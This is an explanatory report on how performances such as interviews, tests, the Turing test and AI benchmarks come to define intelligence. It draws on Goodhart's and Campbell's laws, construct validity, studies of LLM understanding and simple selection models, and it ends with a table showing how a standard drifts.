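# How displayed intelligence becomes the standard for measuring intelligence

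## What does it mean for displayed intelligence to become the standard?

Nobody observes intelligence directly, so teachers, employers and researchers infer it from performances such as a test score, a fluent answer in conversation, a polished essay or, for an AI model, the result on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A performance is a display when somebody takes it as a sign of intelligence. Schools use displays to decide which students to admit, firms use them to decide whom to hire, and AI developers use them to decide which changes to a model count as improvements.

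Displayed intelligence becomes the standard when the people or models chosen for their displays of intelligence then determine what counts as intelligent in the next round of selection. Scholars in several fields have separately identified parts of this process. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) collects cases of measures that drifted away from what they were supposed to track. The cases range from monetary policy and schooling to machine learning and bird courtship, and different fields often have different names for the problem.

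### A firm that hires by interview

Suppose a consulting firm chooses its recruits by interview. The firm wants people with the ability to work out what is wrong with a client's business, including kinds of business they have never seen before. It sees only the display, which is forty minutes of talk. The interviewer rates the talk, and the firm uses the rating as a proxy, a measurable substitute for an ability that is hard to measure directly. Interviewers base their ratings on a standard, which is the rule, seldom written down in full, by which they decide that one answer was cleverer than another.

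An outside criterion is evidence of ability that does not depend on the interview. If a recruit advises a client to close a warehouse, and costs then fall by about as much as the recruit forecast, the firm has such evidence. A glowing annual review from the partner who hired the recruit is much weaker evidence, because the partner may be praising the same qualities he or she liked in the interview, and also has a reason to report that the choice was a good one.

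John and colleagues argue that almost anyone pursuing a complicated goal has to rely on a proxy, and their reasons apply to hiring. When a firm interviews a candidate, it cannot see their future work or foresee every problem they will face. It must still reduce everything it knows about the candidates to a single ranking.

### How the loop closes

Suppose the interview works at first, and candidates who reason well about an invented business problem also tend to reason well about real ones. Interviewers notice this, so the firm makes it a rule to hire the people who interview best. Later applicants hear what the firm likes and rehearse it. (With an AI model, the developer does the rehearsing by training the model until its score goes up.) A few years later, the people hired this way are conducting the interviews, and the partners think of them when they imagine a clever consultant.

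The standard can change when recruits become interviewers. They judge a good answer partly by remembering their own, which showed reasoning but also a certain pace, a habit of numbering the points, and an ease with strangers. Interviewers who cannot tell which of these qualities came from ability will look for all of them, so the next recruits will tend to have them too. This can happen without anyone being foolish or dishonest, and it is regular enough to describe with a simple mathematical model.

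For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera observed the last steps of this process in real firms. She interviewed 120 people who hired for elite American banks, law firms and consultancies between 2006 and 2008, and spent nine months inside one firm's recruiting department. Most of the people judging candidates were working bankers, lawyers and consultants with very little training in interviewing. They had no reliable way to predict how a candidate would perform, so they used their own careers as "models of merit", reasoning that they had done reasonably well and people like them probably would too. One consultant, a former college athlete, ranked the two athletes first and second in a set of invented résumés. He declined to interview the non-athletes, who had higher grades, more prestigious schools and relevant work experience.

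Interviewers also favoured people like themselves when they thought they were rating intellect. Consultancies give candidates a "case", a made-up business problem to talk through for 20 to 30 minutes. Interviewers watching the same display valued different things in it. A consulting director told Rivera that colleagues who were quick at arithmetic wanted to hire people who were also quick at it, while those who, like her, reached the answer by intuition and did the sums afterwards preferred candidates who worked that way.

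Still, the case made a difference. When Rivera asked her interviewees to rank the criteria they used in job interviews, 30 of the 40 from law firms and 26 of the 40 from banks put "fit" first, meaning roughly whether the candidate resembled the people already there in background, pastimes and manner. In consulting, where candidates had a problem to solve, 16 did. A task with some content seems to leave interviewers less room to favor people like themselves. But according to Kellogg Insight's *A Tilted Playing Field* (2015), an account of Rivera's later book, case interviews demand a private language that candidates learn best from people already in the business.

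Rivera's evidence covers hiring only up to the job offer. It is good evidence that judges base the standard on themselves, but it doesn't show whether the firms ended up with less able people or whether the standard gradually changed from one generation of recruits to the next. The firms defended hiring for fit partly as a way to keep staff, but Kellogg Insight reports evidence that recruits from upper-class backgrounds, whom the process favors, may be less likely to stay beyond the first year or two.

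### Accuracy, reactivity and substitution

Once a display of intelligence has become the standard, it may become a less accurate proxy. The people or institutions being measured may also change in response, which social scientists call reactivity. Or the meaning of "intelligent" may shift until it fits the measure, which this report calls substitution. People often conflate these changes under the name Goodhart's law. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, defines the law as the observation that measuring something changes behavior, which is reactivity, and then illustrates it with a slogan about measures becoming less reliable, which is a loss of accuracy.

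Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks wanted a quantity they could steer to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had picked as targets were the worst affected. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a steady pattern in past figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes"; the paper is easiest to find as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. His later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

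His claim was about the relationship between money and incomes. After 1975, a central bank could still count the money accurately but could no longer infer much about incomes from the count. Similarly, an interview may still measure how well people interview long after it has become a weaker guide to how well they work.

That weakening can happen without anyone gaming the measure. John and colleagues make this point with examples from biology and machine learning, where no one could be gaming it deliberately, and it also applies to the firm. Imagine 500 candidates who don't know what the interviewers want and have not prepared. Each rating reflects ability, but also glibness and luck on the day. If the firm takes the ten with the highest ratings, it will tend to take people who had plenty of all three. The recruits will therefore be less able on average than their ratings suggest, even though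 no candidate has changed and the partners still mean the same thing by "able". The more extreme the ratings, the larger the shortfall.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the classic statement of reactivity. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in 1974, Dartmouth College issued it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), and most writers cite the 1979 journal version. They call his conclusion Campbell's law, though he counted it as two laws. As reprinted in Campbell (2011), these are that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell said both held "at least" for the United States and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

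The anecdotes are good, though, and they show how the two laws differ. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they solved. Some officers corrupted the number by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. Elsewhere, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed, so the pressure was also corrupting the administration of justice. Campbell also observed that people in Chicago trusted the census, which had few safeguards, more than the vote count, which had many. He thought they were right, because jobs and money depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for much.

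The popular slogan, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later still. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. FORRT notes that she was speaking of examination performance, and Goodhart credits her with restating his idea. Her larger theme, that audit "does more than monitor" and can endanger the institution it is meant to check, is closer to Campbell's second law.

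People can change their behavior in response to a measure without making it less accurate. If every applicant to the consulting firm takes the same preparatory course and every rating rises by one point, the ranking stays the same, though the applicants have spent time preparing and the firm has to raise its pass mark. John and colleagues allow for this case, in which a proxy inflates but remains informative. The course may also make people better at analyzing businesses, so that their displayed and actual ability rise together.

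Substitution is harder to notice, because once it is complete, people mean the score when they use the word and have no grounds for complaint. Campbell describes a failed attempt at it. In Texarkana, private contractors gave struggling pupils extra teaching and were paid according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. They turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. This argument had a respectable precedent, since the psychologist Edwin Boring had defined intelligence in 1923 as what the tests test, but most people thought the affair a scandal. Behavior had changed in Texarkana and the scores had lost their value, but the public still meant the same thing by "education" as before.

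The meaning of "bright" can also change while the ratings stay accurate. At the consulting firm, nobody rehearses and the ratings predict good work as well as they ever did, but the partners begin to describe a colleague who interviews badly and serves clients brilliantly as "effective, not really bright". The essay *Goodhart as epistemologist* attributes a related idea to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Institutions need measures that people can compare from one place to another, and a grade is easier to compare than a full picture of what a student has learned, so people come to care about the grade. This can happen without much cheating.

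### Construct validity

A change of meaning is sometimes an improvement. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the thermometer as an example. People first judged heat by touch, and mercury was of interest only because it rose when things felt hotter. Then people found that observers agreed well when they read the mercury, that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and that the pressure of a gas varied almost linearly with the reading. Eventually a theory of heat explained why the mercury expanded. By then nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch, although touch had been the original criterion.

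Cronbach and Meehl put intelligence testing in the same class. Psychologists kept Alfred Binet's early scale because children's scores on it tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers complained that the child was stupid, a psychologist would trust the score and ask what was distorting the teachers' judgment or holding back the child's schoolwork. Cronbach and Meehl regard this as legitimate progress. They may be right, but their paragraph on Binet contains nothing that corresponds to the melting points.

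In psychological testing, a construct is a quality, such as anxiety or intelligence, that researchers suppose people have and show in their test performance. A test has construct validity to the degree that evidence supports interpreting its scores as measures of that quality. The idea is meant for cases where no single criterion is good enough to settle whether a test measures the quality.

Cronbach and Meehl describe an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam (1 would be a perfect match, 0 none at all). The scores can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation. Calling it a test of anxiety requires more evidence, because it might equally be a test of academic ambition. So they add more imaginary results. The scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is,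 and at 0.55 with how badly the student thinks under painful electric shocks. They have almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The case for "anxiety" rests on the whole pattern of results, each of which could have gone the other way.

The same reasoning now applies to machines. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define the construct validity of an AI benchmark as the degree to which its score is evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. They write that a high score on a benchmark for "intelligence" "may be irrelevant or even misleading" if the benchmark has little construct validity.

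Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when the measures share a source. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against the opinion of a psychiatrist, then learning that the psychiatrist called a patient rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The psychiatrist's opinion is then one more sample of behavior, with no special authority over the test. An interviewer's rating and a partner's annual review may agree for a similar reason, if both learned in the same firm what cleverness sounds like. In Texarkana, it took an outside evaluator to discover the coaching. The coaching was meant to raise scores, so higher scores alone could not show whether the children had learned anything more. For any person or model that meets the standard, the useful question is therefore whether there is evidence of ability that the display did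 not produce.

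## Is there more to intelligence than its display?

Asking for evidence of ability beyond its display assumes that ability is more than its display. If being intelligent just means performing well on the right tasks, then a firm that hires the best performers has hired the most intelligent people, and there is no hidden quality it could have missed. Psychologists and philosophers have defended versions of this view for a century, and the versions worth debating are more modest than the slogans people remember.

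### Definitions by performance

The remark that intelligence is what the tests test, which lent some respectability to the contractors in Texarkana, comes from Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). Boring started from the observations that people who take the same test get very different scores, that they cannot change their scores much by trying harder a second time, and that another test ranks them in roughly the same order. The tests were measuring something stable, which he proposed to call intelligence. He meant the definition as a starting point, to serve "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He would have preferred a technical term, because the everyday word means much more.

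Boring also knew that some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests. He did not doubt the surgeons' value to the army. He thought their low scores implied only that they had become competent relatively late. That is a claim about how long it takes people to learn surgery, and it could be false. So even Boring, who coined the slogan, expected to learn something about life outside the test from a score.

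Alan Turing, the British computer pioneer, made a bolder substitution in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He set aside the question of whether machines can think and proposed a game in its place. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which present themselves as the human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. Typed conversation can turn to almost any subject, so the interrogator may ask for a poem, then a sum, then a chess move. (People often attach a pass mark to the test, under which interrogators must be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a separate forecast about machines around the year 2000.)

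*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) summarizes Turing's reasoning that if people cannot tell a human from a machine, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. This argument is more a demand for consistency than a definition of intelligence. People credit one another with intelligence based on what they say and do, and Turing asked them to treat machines the same way.

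In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro defends judging intelligence by performance. He takes intelligence to be the capacity to achieve goals through flexible behavior across a wide range of environments, especially new ones. Biologists call octopuses intelligent because they solve novel problems and use tools, and nobody insists on first finding an intelligence substance in their nervous systems. Philosophers call this approach functionalism, meaning that what counts is what a thing can do, whatever it is made of.

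A creature can do far more than anyone has seen it do. A test samples only a few of its possible performances, and people can prepare for those few. A display can therefore mislead even if intelligence is nothing more than performance, so a functionalist has as much reason as anyone to worry when a firm hires people after a forty-minute conversation.

Rapaport (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist, comes closer to treating displayed intelligence as the standard. He allows that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may not be intelligent, but he holds that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent. He may well be right about how people will treat machines. But this standard makes the answer depend on people's judgment, and judges who see merit in candidates like themselves may not be reliable.

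### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test but that, he thought, plainly had no intelligence.

1. A typed conversation with a time limit can go in only finitely many ways, because the keyboard has finitely many characters and nobody can type without limit.
2. In principle, then, a very patient team could list every message an interrogator might open with, choose a sensible reply to each, list everything the interrogator might type next, and carry on to the end of the allotted time.
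3. A machine could store the result as a table. At each turn it would find the conversation so far and print the reply beside it.
4. The machine would converse as sensibly as the people who wrote the table, so it would pass.
5. Yet the machine works nothing out. Its authors did all the thinking in advance.
6. So the capacity to converse sensibly is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the machine arrives at what it prints.

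The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Gilestro says it would be larger than the observable universe, and a rough calculation supports this. If the interrogator can choose from a billion messages at each turn, which is a low estimate, the table needs 10⁸¹ entries after nine turns. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. In Jones and Bergen's longer games, which lasted fifteen minutes, the interrogator typically sent about eleven messages to each witness.

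The arithmetic doesn't refute Block's argument, because he was attacking a definition, which a single imaginable counterexample can refute. But it does preserve the test's value as evidence, since any machine that passes a demanding test in the actual universe must be doing something more efficient than looking up whole conversations. Gilestro makes the same point about language models. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text takes up between 4 and 15 terabytes. The model is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text, so it cannot be storing all of it and must have extracted patterns.

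This rules out Block's table, but a model that isn't such a table may still be far from understanding. It could store the questions that matter for a particular exam and handle the rest with crude patterns. Gilestro concedes that what sort of patterns models extract is an open question. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then examined its internal workings and found an accurate representation of the board, which the training data did not include.

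A functionalist can also object that the table is finite. A table built for an hour of conversation has nothing to print in the sixty-first minute, whereas people take one another to be intelligent because their ability to respond sensibly seems to have no such limit. On this view, an open-ended range of sensible performance is all the evidence anyone could need. A defender of Block will answer that human lives are finite too, so a table for a whole lifetime is no less possible in principle. This dispute is about a machine that cannot exist, and both sides could still agree that a wide range of unprepared performance is very good evidence of intelligence in real machines.

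### Measuring how fast a system learns

Engineers can build a simpler program similar to Block's table. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a program that stores situations with a good action for each, and treats any new situation like the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited practice data, it could do well at any video game, but it could not handle situations very different from those it had stored.

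Chollet, then a researcher at Google, concluded that developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of a task, as the makers of chess programs did, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI trained a program on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. Within days of the program's public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

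Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and Chollet argues that this takes a general capacity for learning that the person could have applied to other things. A chess program can play well without that capacity. The engineers who built it have the capacity, and their program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

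He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a stated range of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks they did not know in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up with more skill. It gets more credit when the final test differs more from the practice. His formal version separates the learner from what he calls a skill program, the fixed set of abilities that the learner produces for one task. The final test is run only on the skill program, but he attributes the intelligence to the learner that produced it. To compare people and machines fairly, he proposed a set of puzzles called ARC that assume only the knowledge people have almost from birth, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be compared.

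Block's machine has no intelligence under Chollet's definition, however well it talks, because its programmers gave it everything in advance and it learns nothing. But the definition still relies partly on display. It considers both a system's score and how the system achieved it, which can't be determined from the answers alone. That history is valuable when it is known, but with today's language models it often isn't, because the training data are so vast that outsiders can seldom establish whether a given problem was in them. Outsiders must then rely on performance on unfamiliar tasks, which is harder to fake but is still a display of intelligence.

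Chollet wanted a definition of intelligence that could guide research, and he does not claim that his is the only true one. He warned that people who optimize for a single measure take shortcuts with whatever it leaves out, and they could do the same with his. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue about his proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is one way of showing intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence comes down to it. An elderly judge who has stopped picking up new skills, but who still grasps the heart of a case before anyone else, seems intelligent in a way that the definition would count as mere skill.

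### What a right answer shows about a person and about a model

A test that is good evidence about people can be poor evidence about machines. Suppose a pupil believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables. She will make the same mistake when she defines a haiku and whenever she writes one. People misunderstand things in a limited number of systematic ways, so an examiner can catch nearly all of these misunderstandings with a few well-chosen questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of questions a keystone.

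Their formal version shows where the inference could fail. Here *f*\* is the correct understanding of a concept, and *H* is the set of all the ways people actually understand or misunderstand it. A keystone *S* is a smallest set of questions such that any understanding *f* in *H* that agrees with *f*\* on every question in *S* must equal *f*\*. This guarantee covers only understandings in *H*, so a model that can misunderstand a haiku in a way no person does may answer the whole keystone correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. They call this "potemkin" understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend, and conclude that a test made for people is valid for a model if the model's possible misunderstandings match people's.

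Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models could use the concepts they could define. The models correctly defined 94.2% of the concepts, which came from a set of 32 in literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. But when asked to produce an example of a concept they had defined correctly, or to edit one so that it did or did not fit, they failed 40% of the time. They also misjudged whether an example fitted about 28% of the time, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

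The researchers also tested for inconsistency by having a model produce an example or non-example of a concept and later asking it, in a separate query, whether the result was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the newer o3-mini scored 0.03. In another procedure, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. The average failure rate was 0.62, with 1 again equivalent to guessing, and o3-mini did no better than average.

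The comparison with people is weak because Mancoridis and colleagues do not give a human failure rate. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the failure is peculiar to machines. They address the worry that people might fail these tasks too with examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. But plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and miss it in a story, which is why examiners seldom stop at definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues partly meet this objection by crediting a model with a concept only if it had also classified several examples correctly. With that requirement added, the model's later answers improved only modestly.

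The newest models in the study are also several generations behind those of late 2026. They date from early 2025, and inconsistency had already fallen between GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the study's rates should not be assumed to hold for current models. Only a rerun on current models could show whether the failures persist. Whatever the rates, someone who infers broad understanding from a model's exam result needs a reason to think that the model fails in the same ways people do.

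Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree that machines will fail in ways people don't, but deny that this makes them unintelligent. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. There are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them, so no single scale can rank a person against a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be superhuman at some tasks, subhuman at others, and prone to surprising mistakes even where they excel. People are subject to optical illusions that might look ridiculous to a creature immune to them, but nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

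Chilson and Schwitzgebel take their examples from image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people don't notice, yet a program will mislabel it. Some critics took this as proof that such programs had learned nothing real. Researchers later found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither a bizarre failure at one task nor a brilliant result on one, such as an IQ test, shows whether a system has general intelligence.

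This argument is sound but limited, because a failure rate measured across 32 concepts is stronger evidence than one bizarre mistake. A model that gets two in five applications wrong is a poor choice for applying those concepts, however strange its intelligence. The two papers are compatible if we stop inferring a machine's other abilities from a few good answers, a shortcut that works with people. Evidence of a machine's ability has to come from tasks much closer to the ones in question.

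### Refusing to count any performance

Some critics go further and hold that no performance by a machine would be evidence of intelligence. Gilestro calls this the mimicry trap. His main example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of accomplished poems in 1773. Printers had doubted that an African woman could have written them, so eighteen prominent Bostonians signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later declared the poems "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro thinks nothing she wrote could have changed Jefferson's mind, because Jefferson had already decided what an African could be. Gilestro says the moral stakes are not comparable with those of AI, but he argues that the critics' reasoning has the same fault as Jefferson's.

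He faults the argument that models cannot understand anything because they work by statistics. He replies that brains work by electrochemical signals between cells, and no single cell understands anything either. He would ask critics what evidence would change their minds.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that general intelligence in machines is mathematically impossible. Machine learning relies on the future resembling the training data, they say, but human beings and their surroundings keep changing in ways that no sample of the past can capture, so good results on past data guarantee nothing about new situations. The lack of a guarantee does not prove impossibility, however, and people too must meet new situations with what they learned from old ones. Landgrebe and Smith's thesis is still open to evidence, because the capacities they say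 no program will reproduce include dialogue and spontaneous adaptation to novel situations, and we can observe whether a program does these things.

Gilestro also overreaches when he calls the contamination objection unfalsifiable by design. This common objection to impressive results is that the problem or its answer may have been in the training data. Yet he then describes a team that ran a model on 700 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, obtained what seemed to be new solutions to five, and searched the model's reasoning for signs that it had retrieved them. The search could not settle the matter completely, but it shows that researchers can investigate contamination.

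He also asks critics to apply the same standard to people and machines. The keystone argument shows why that is harder than it sounds. If people and models go wrong in different ways, the same score supports different conclusions about them, so it would be a mistake to treat the scores alike. To be consistent, critics must ask in each case what else the score makes likely, and accept the answer whether it favors people or machines.

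### Dropping a test once machines pass it

Machines passed Turing's test in results that first circulated in 2025. Jones and Bergen had 284 people play 1,023 five-minute games in which an interrogator typed to a person and an AI system side by side. They instructed some models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had those instructions, interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of games, well above the 50% that guessing would produce. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56%. GPT-5 reached 59% in a later round of fifteen-minute games.

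The result was not limited to English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish judges would be able to tell a model working in Finnish from a human, but in 36 games their final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. These verdicts give no sign that the judges could tell the difference, though 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability.

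By then many researchers had given up on the test. Nature's *ChatGPT broke the Turing test* (2023) reported a race for new ways to assess AI. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reported that speakers at a Royal Society meeting in October 2025, held for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, called for the test to be retired. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated people, who are "incredibly easy" to fool.

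Such revisions have a long history. Chess seemed to require all of rational thought until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, after which many people called chess calculation. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who responded to each success with "that's not thinking", and researchers came to call this habit the AI effect. Gilestro sees the treatment of the Turing test as the latest case of critics discarding a benchmark as soon as a machine meets it.

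This differs from the loop at the consulting firm, where the people who interviewed well became the interviewers. After models passed Turing's test, people rather than the models decided whether to keep it. Those people had never had to pass it themselves, so they could discard it without hurting their own standing. A partner who threw out the case interview would cast doubt on the grounds for his own selection. This suggests that a display is more likely to become a fixed standard where the judges owe their positions to it.

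People who are free to revise a standard can revise it unfairly, and the timing of a revision does not show whether it was fair. Some objections to the Turing test were published long before any machine passed it. Block made his in 1981, and in 2019 Chollet called the test a red herring because it relied on human judges without clearly defining what they were judging. An objection made after a machine passes can also be sound, because the pass may provide new evidence. The psychologist Allen Newell had good reason to think that chess involved planning, learning and complex perception, because in people it does. It became clear that chess did not require them only when a machine played it superbly and could do nothing else.

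Revising the standard is justified when there is evidence, other than who passed, that the score no longer reflects the ability. The Turing test results provide such evidence. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, over the real person in 23% of games. They chose GPT-4o, a far more capable system, in 21% when it had no persona. They chose GPT-4.5 in 36% without its slang-using persona, and the page of instructions for that persona doubled its score. Jones and Bergen report that interrogators mostly made small talk, and few asked the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had in mind. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how well a witness fits people's idea of a human being, which in 1950 would have been hard to separate from intelligence.

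Another complaint made at the Royal Society is much weaker. Communications of the ACM quotes Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, calling the test irrelevant because language models are "just sequence prediction machines". The quoted objection includes no example of a task that a model would fail despite passing the test, and it would apply equally to a model that could do everything a person can. Critics who want a new standard can avoid suspicion of moving the goalposts by saying beforehand what result would satisfy them.

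Anyone who rejects the Turing test because passing it is a poor guide to ability must also stop using failure as evidence against machines. GPT-4o did no better on the test than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but that result was as poor a guide to GPT-4o's ability as passing was to GPT-4.5's.

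## How does selecting on display change the standard?

Partners who owe their jobs to an interview have a motive for keeping it, but a standard can change even when the judges have no such motive and the candidates don't prepare. Simple arithmetic shows how, starting with how much ability to expect from someone with a good score.

### Ability behind a high score

Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of ability and display skill, where display skill covers everything else that raises the score, such as polish, confidence and luck on the day. The two are independent, and each is normally distributed among the candidates with an average of zero. Ability has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and display skill has a variance of *v*.

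The correlation between score and ability is then 1/√(1 + *v*). It is 0.71 if display skill varies as much as ability (*v* = 1), and 0.45 if *v* is 4. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the same formula for any goal and any measure whose error is unrelated to the goal.

On average, each trait contributes to a high score in proportion to its variance. A candidate who scores 3 therefore has an expected ability of 3/(1 + *v*), which is 1.5 when *v* is 1 and 0.6 when *v* is 4. When *v* is 1 and the consulting firm picks ten people from 500, the ten average about 3.4 on the interview and about 1.7 in ability. A perfect test of ability would have found ten people averaging about 2.4, but the interview is still well worth having, because choosing at random would have produced an average of 0.

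Among the ten recruits, though, the correlation between score and ability is only about 0.32, because they all have high scores and the remaining differences in score come mostly from display skill. A firm that compares its recruits' interview ratings with their later work will find a weak relationship even if the interview successfully selected able people. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normal errors this correlation shrinks towards zero as the selection threshold rises, but extremely slowly. In this example it would still be about 0.19 among the top one in a million.

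A preparatory course that adds one point to everybody's display skill changes neither the correlation nor the ranking. It misleads only a judge who still uses last year's norms, who would expect an ability of 1.5 from someone who scores 3, when the right figure is now 1. Unequal gains do more harm because they spread candidates further apart in display skill. Coaching that raised *v* from 1 to 4 would cut the correlation from 0.71 to 0.45 without changing anyone's ability. Ability and display skill may also be related. If able people can produce a display more easily than others, the display is better evidence of ability than the formula implies.

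### Rare but enormous errors

Very large errors almost never happen under a normal distribution, but they are more common in some displays. If a few candidates have bought the answers to an exam, most scores contain a small error and a few contain a huge one, and most of the people at the very top are buyers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the outcome depends on how common such extreme errors are. Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the bar is so high that nobody clears it without a large error in their favor. If the errors are exponentially distributed, people who clear the bar overshoot it by the same amount on average, whatever their ability, so above the bar a higher score is no evidence of more ability.

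If the error follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, people who needed a larger error to reach the bar also tend to overshoot it by more. Among the people who pass, a higher score is therefore a sign of lower ability. For example, if the bar is at 3 and the error has the exponent that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their charts, people with an ability of 0 who pass score 5 on average, and those with an ability of 1 score about 4.3.

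This can happen even with a measure that looks excellent across the whole population. For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a correlation of 0.9 may not justify selecting fewer than the top 49%, and that safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that ability has a ceiling. When ability also had a long tail, the harm began only with much stricter selection, at around the top one in four million in one of their examples. If extreme ability is more common than extreme error, the measure becomes more accurate among the highest scorers. A test can therefore reliably find prodigies if real differences between people are larger than any that luck or coaching could produce.

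*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimizing a proxy as "actively harmful" once stricter selection starts to worsen results on the goal. Those results are worse than gentler selection would produce. As long as the proxy's error is unrelated to ability, the people above a cut-off are still at least as able on average as the whole pool of applicants, because more ability always makes it easier to clear the cut-off.

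That floor may not hold if error depends on ability. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates are the most prone to enormous errors, and the average quality of those selected falls without limit as the bar rises. The exam with answers for sale could work in a similar way if the weakest candidates were the most eager to buy them. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that when extreme values of both error and goal are rare, dependence between them does not change the kind of outcome.

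### A standard that drifts

The judges in these calculations never change their scoring rule. In the next model, which is this report's own illustration, the people the judges select write the rule for the following round.

Judges first score candidates on ability and display skill, weighted equally, and select the highest scorers. The new judges then weight each trait by how far the average for those just selected exceeds the average for all applicants. Rivera's interviewers did something similar when they used their own careers as models of merit.

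If ability has a variance of 1 and display skill a variance of 2, the recruits will lead other applicants by twice as much in display skill as in ability, so the new judges will give display skill twice the weight. In the next round the variances stay the same, so this doubled weight makes the recruits' lead in display skill four times their lead in ability. Each round multiplies each trait's weight by its variance.

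| Round | Display's share of the weight | Correlation of score with ability | Average ability of the top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

By the sixth round, the firm's recruits are barely more able than applicants chosen at random, even though nobody has rehearsed or cheated and the applicants are as able as ever. The recruits' scores are still as far above the other applicants' scores as they were in round one, so partners who look only at scores will see nothing wrong.

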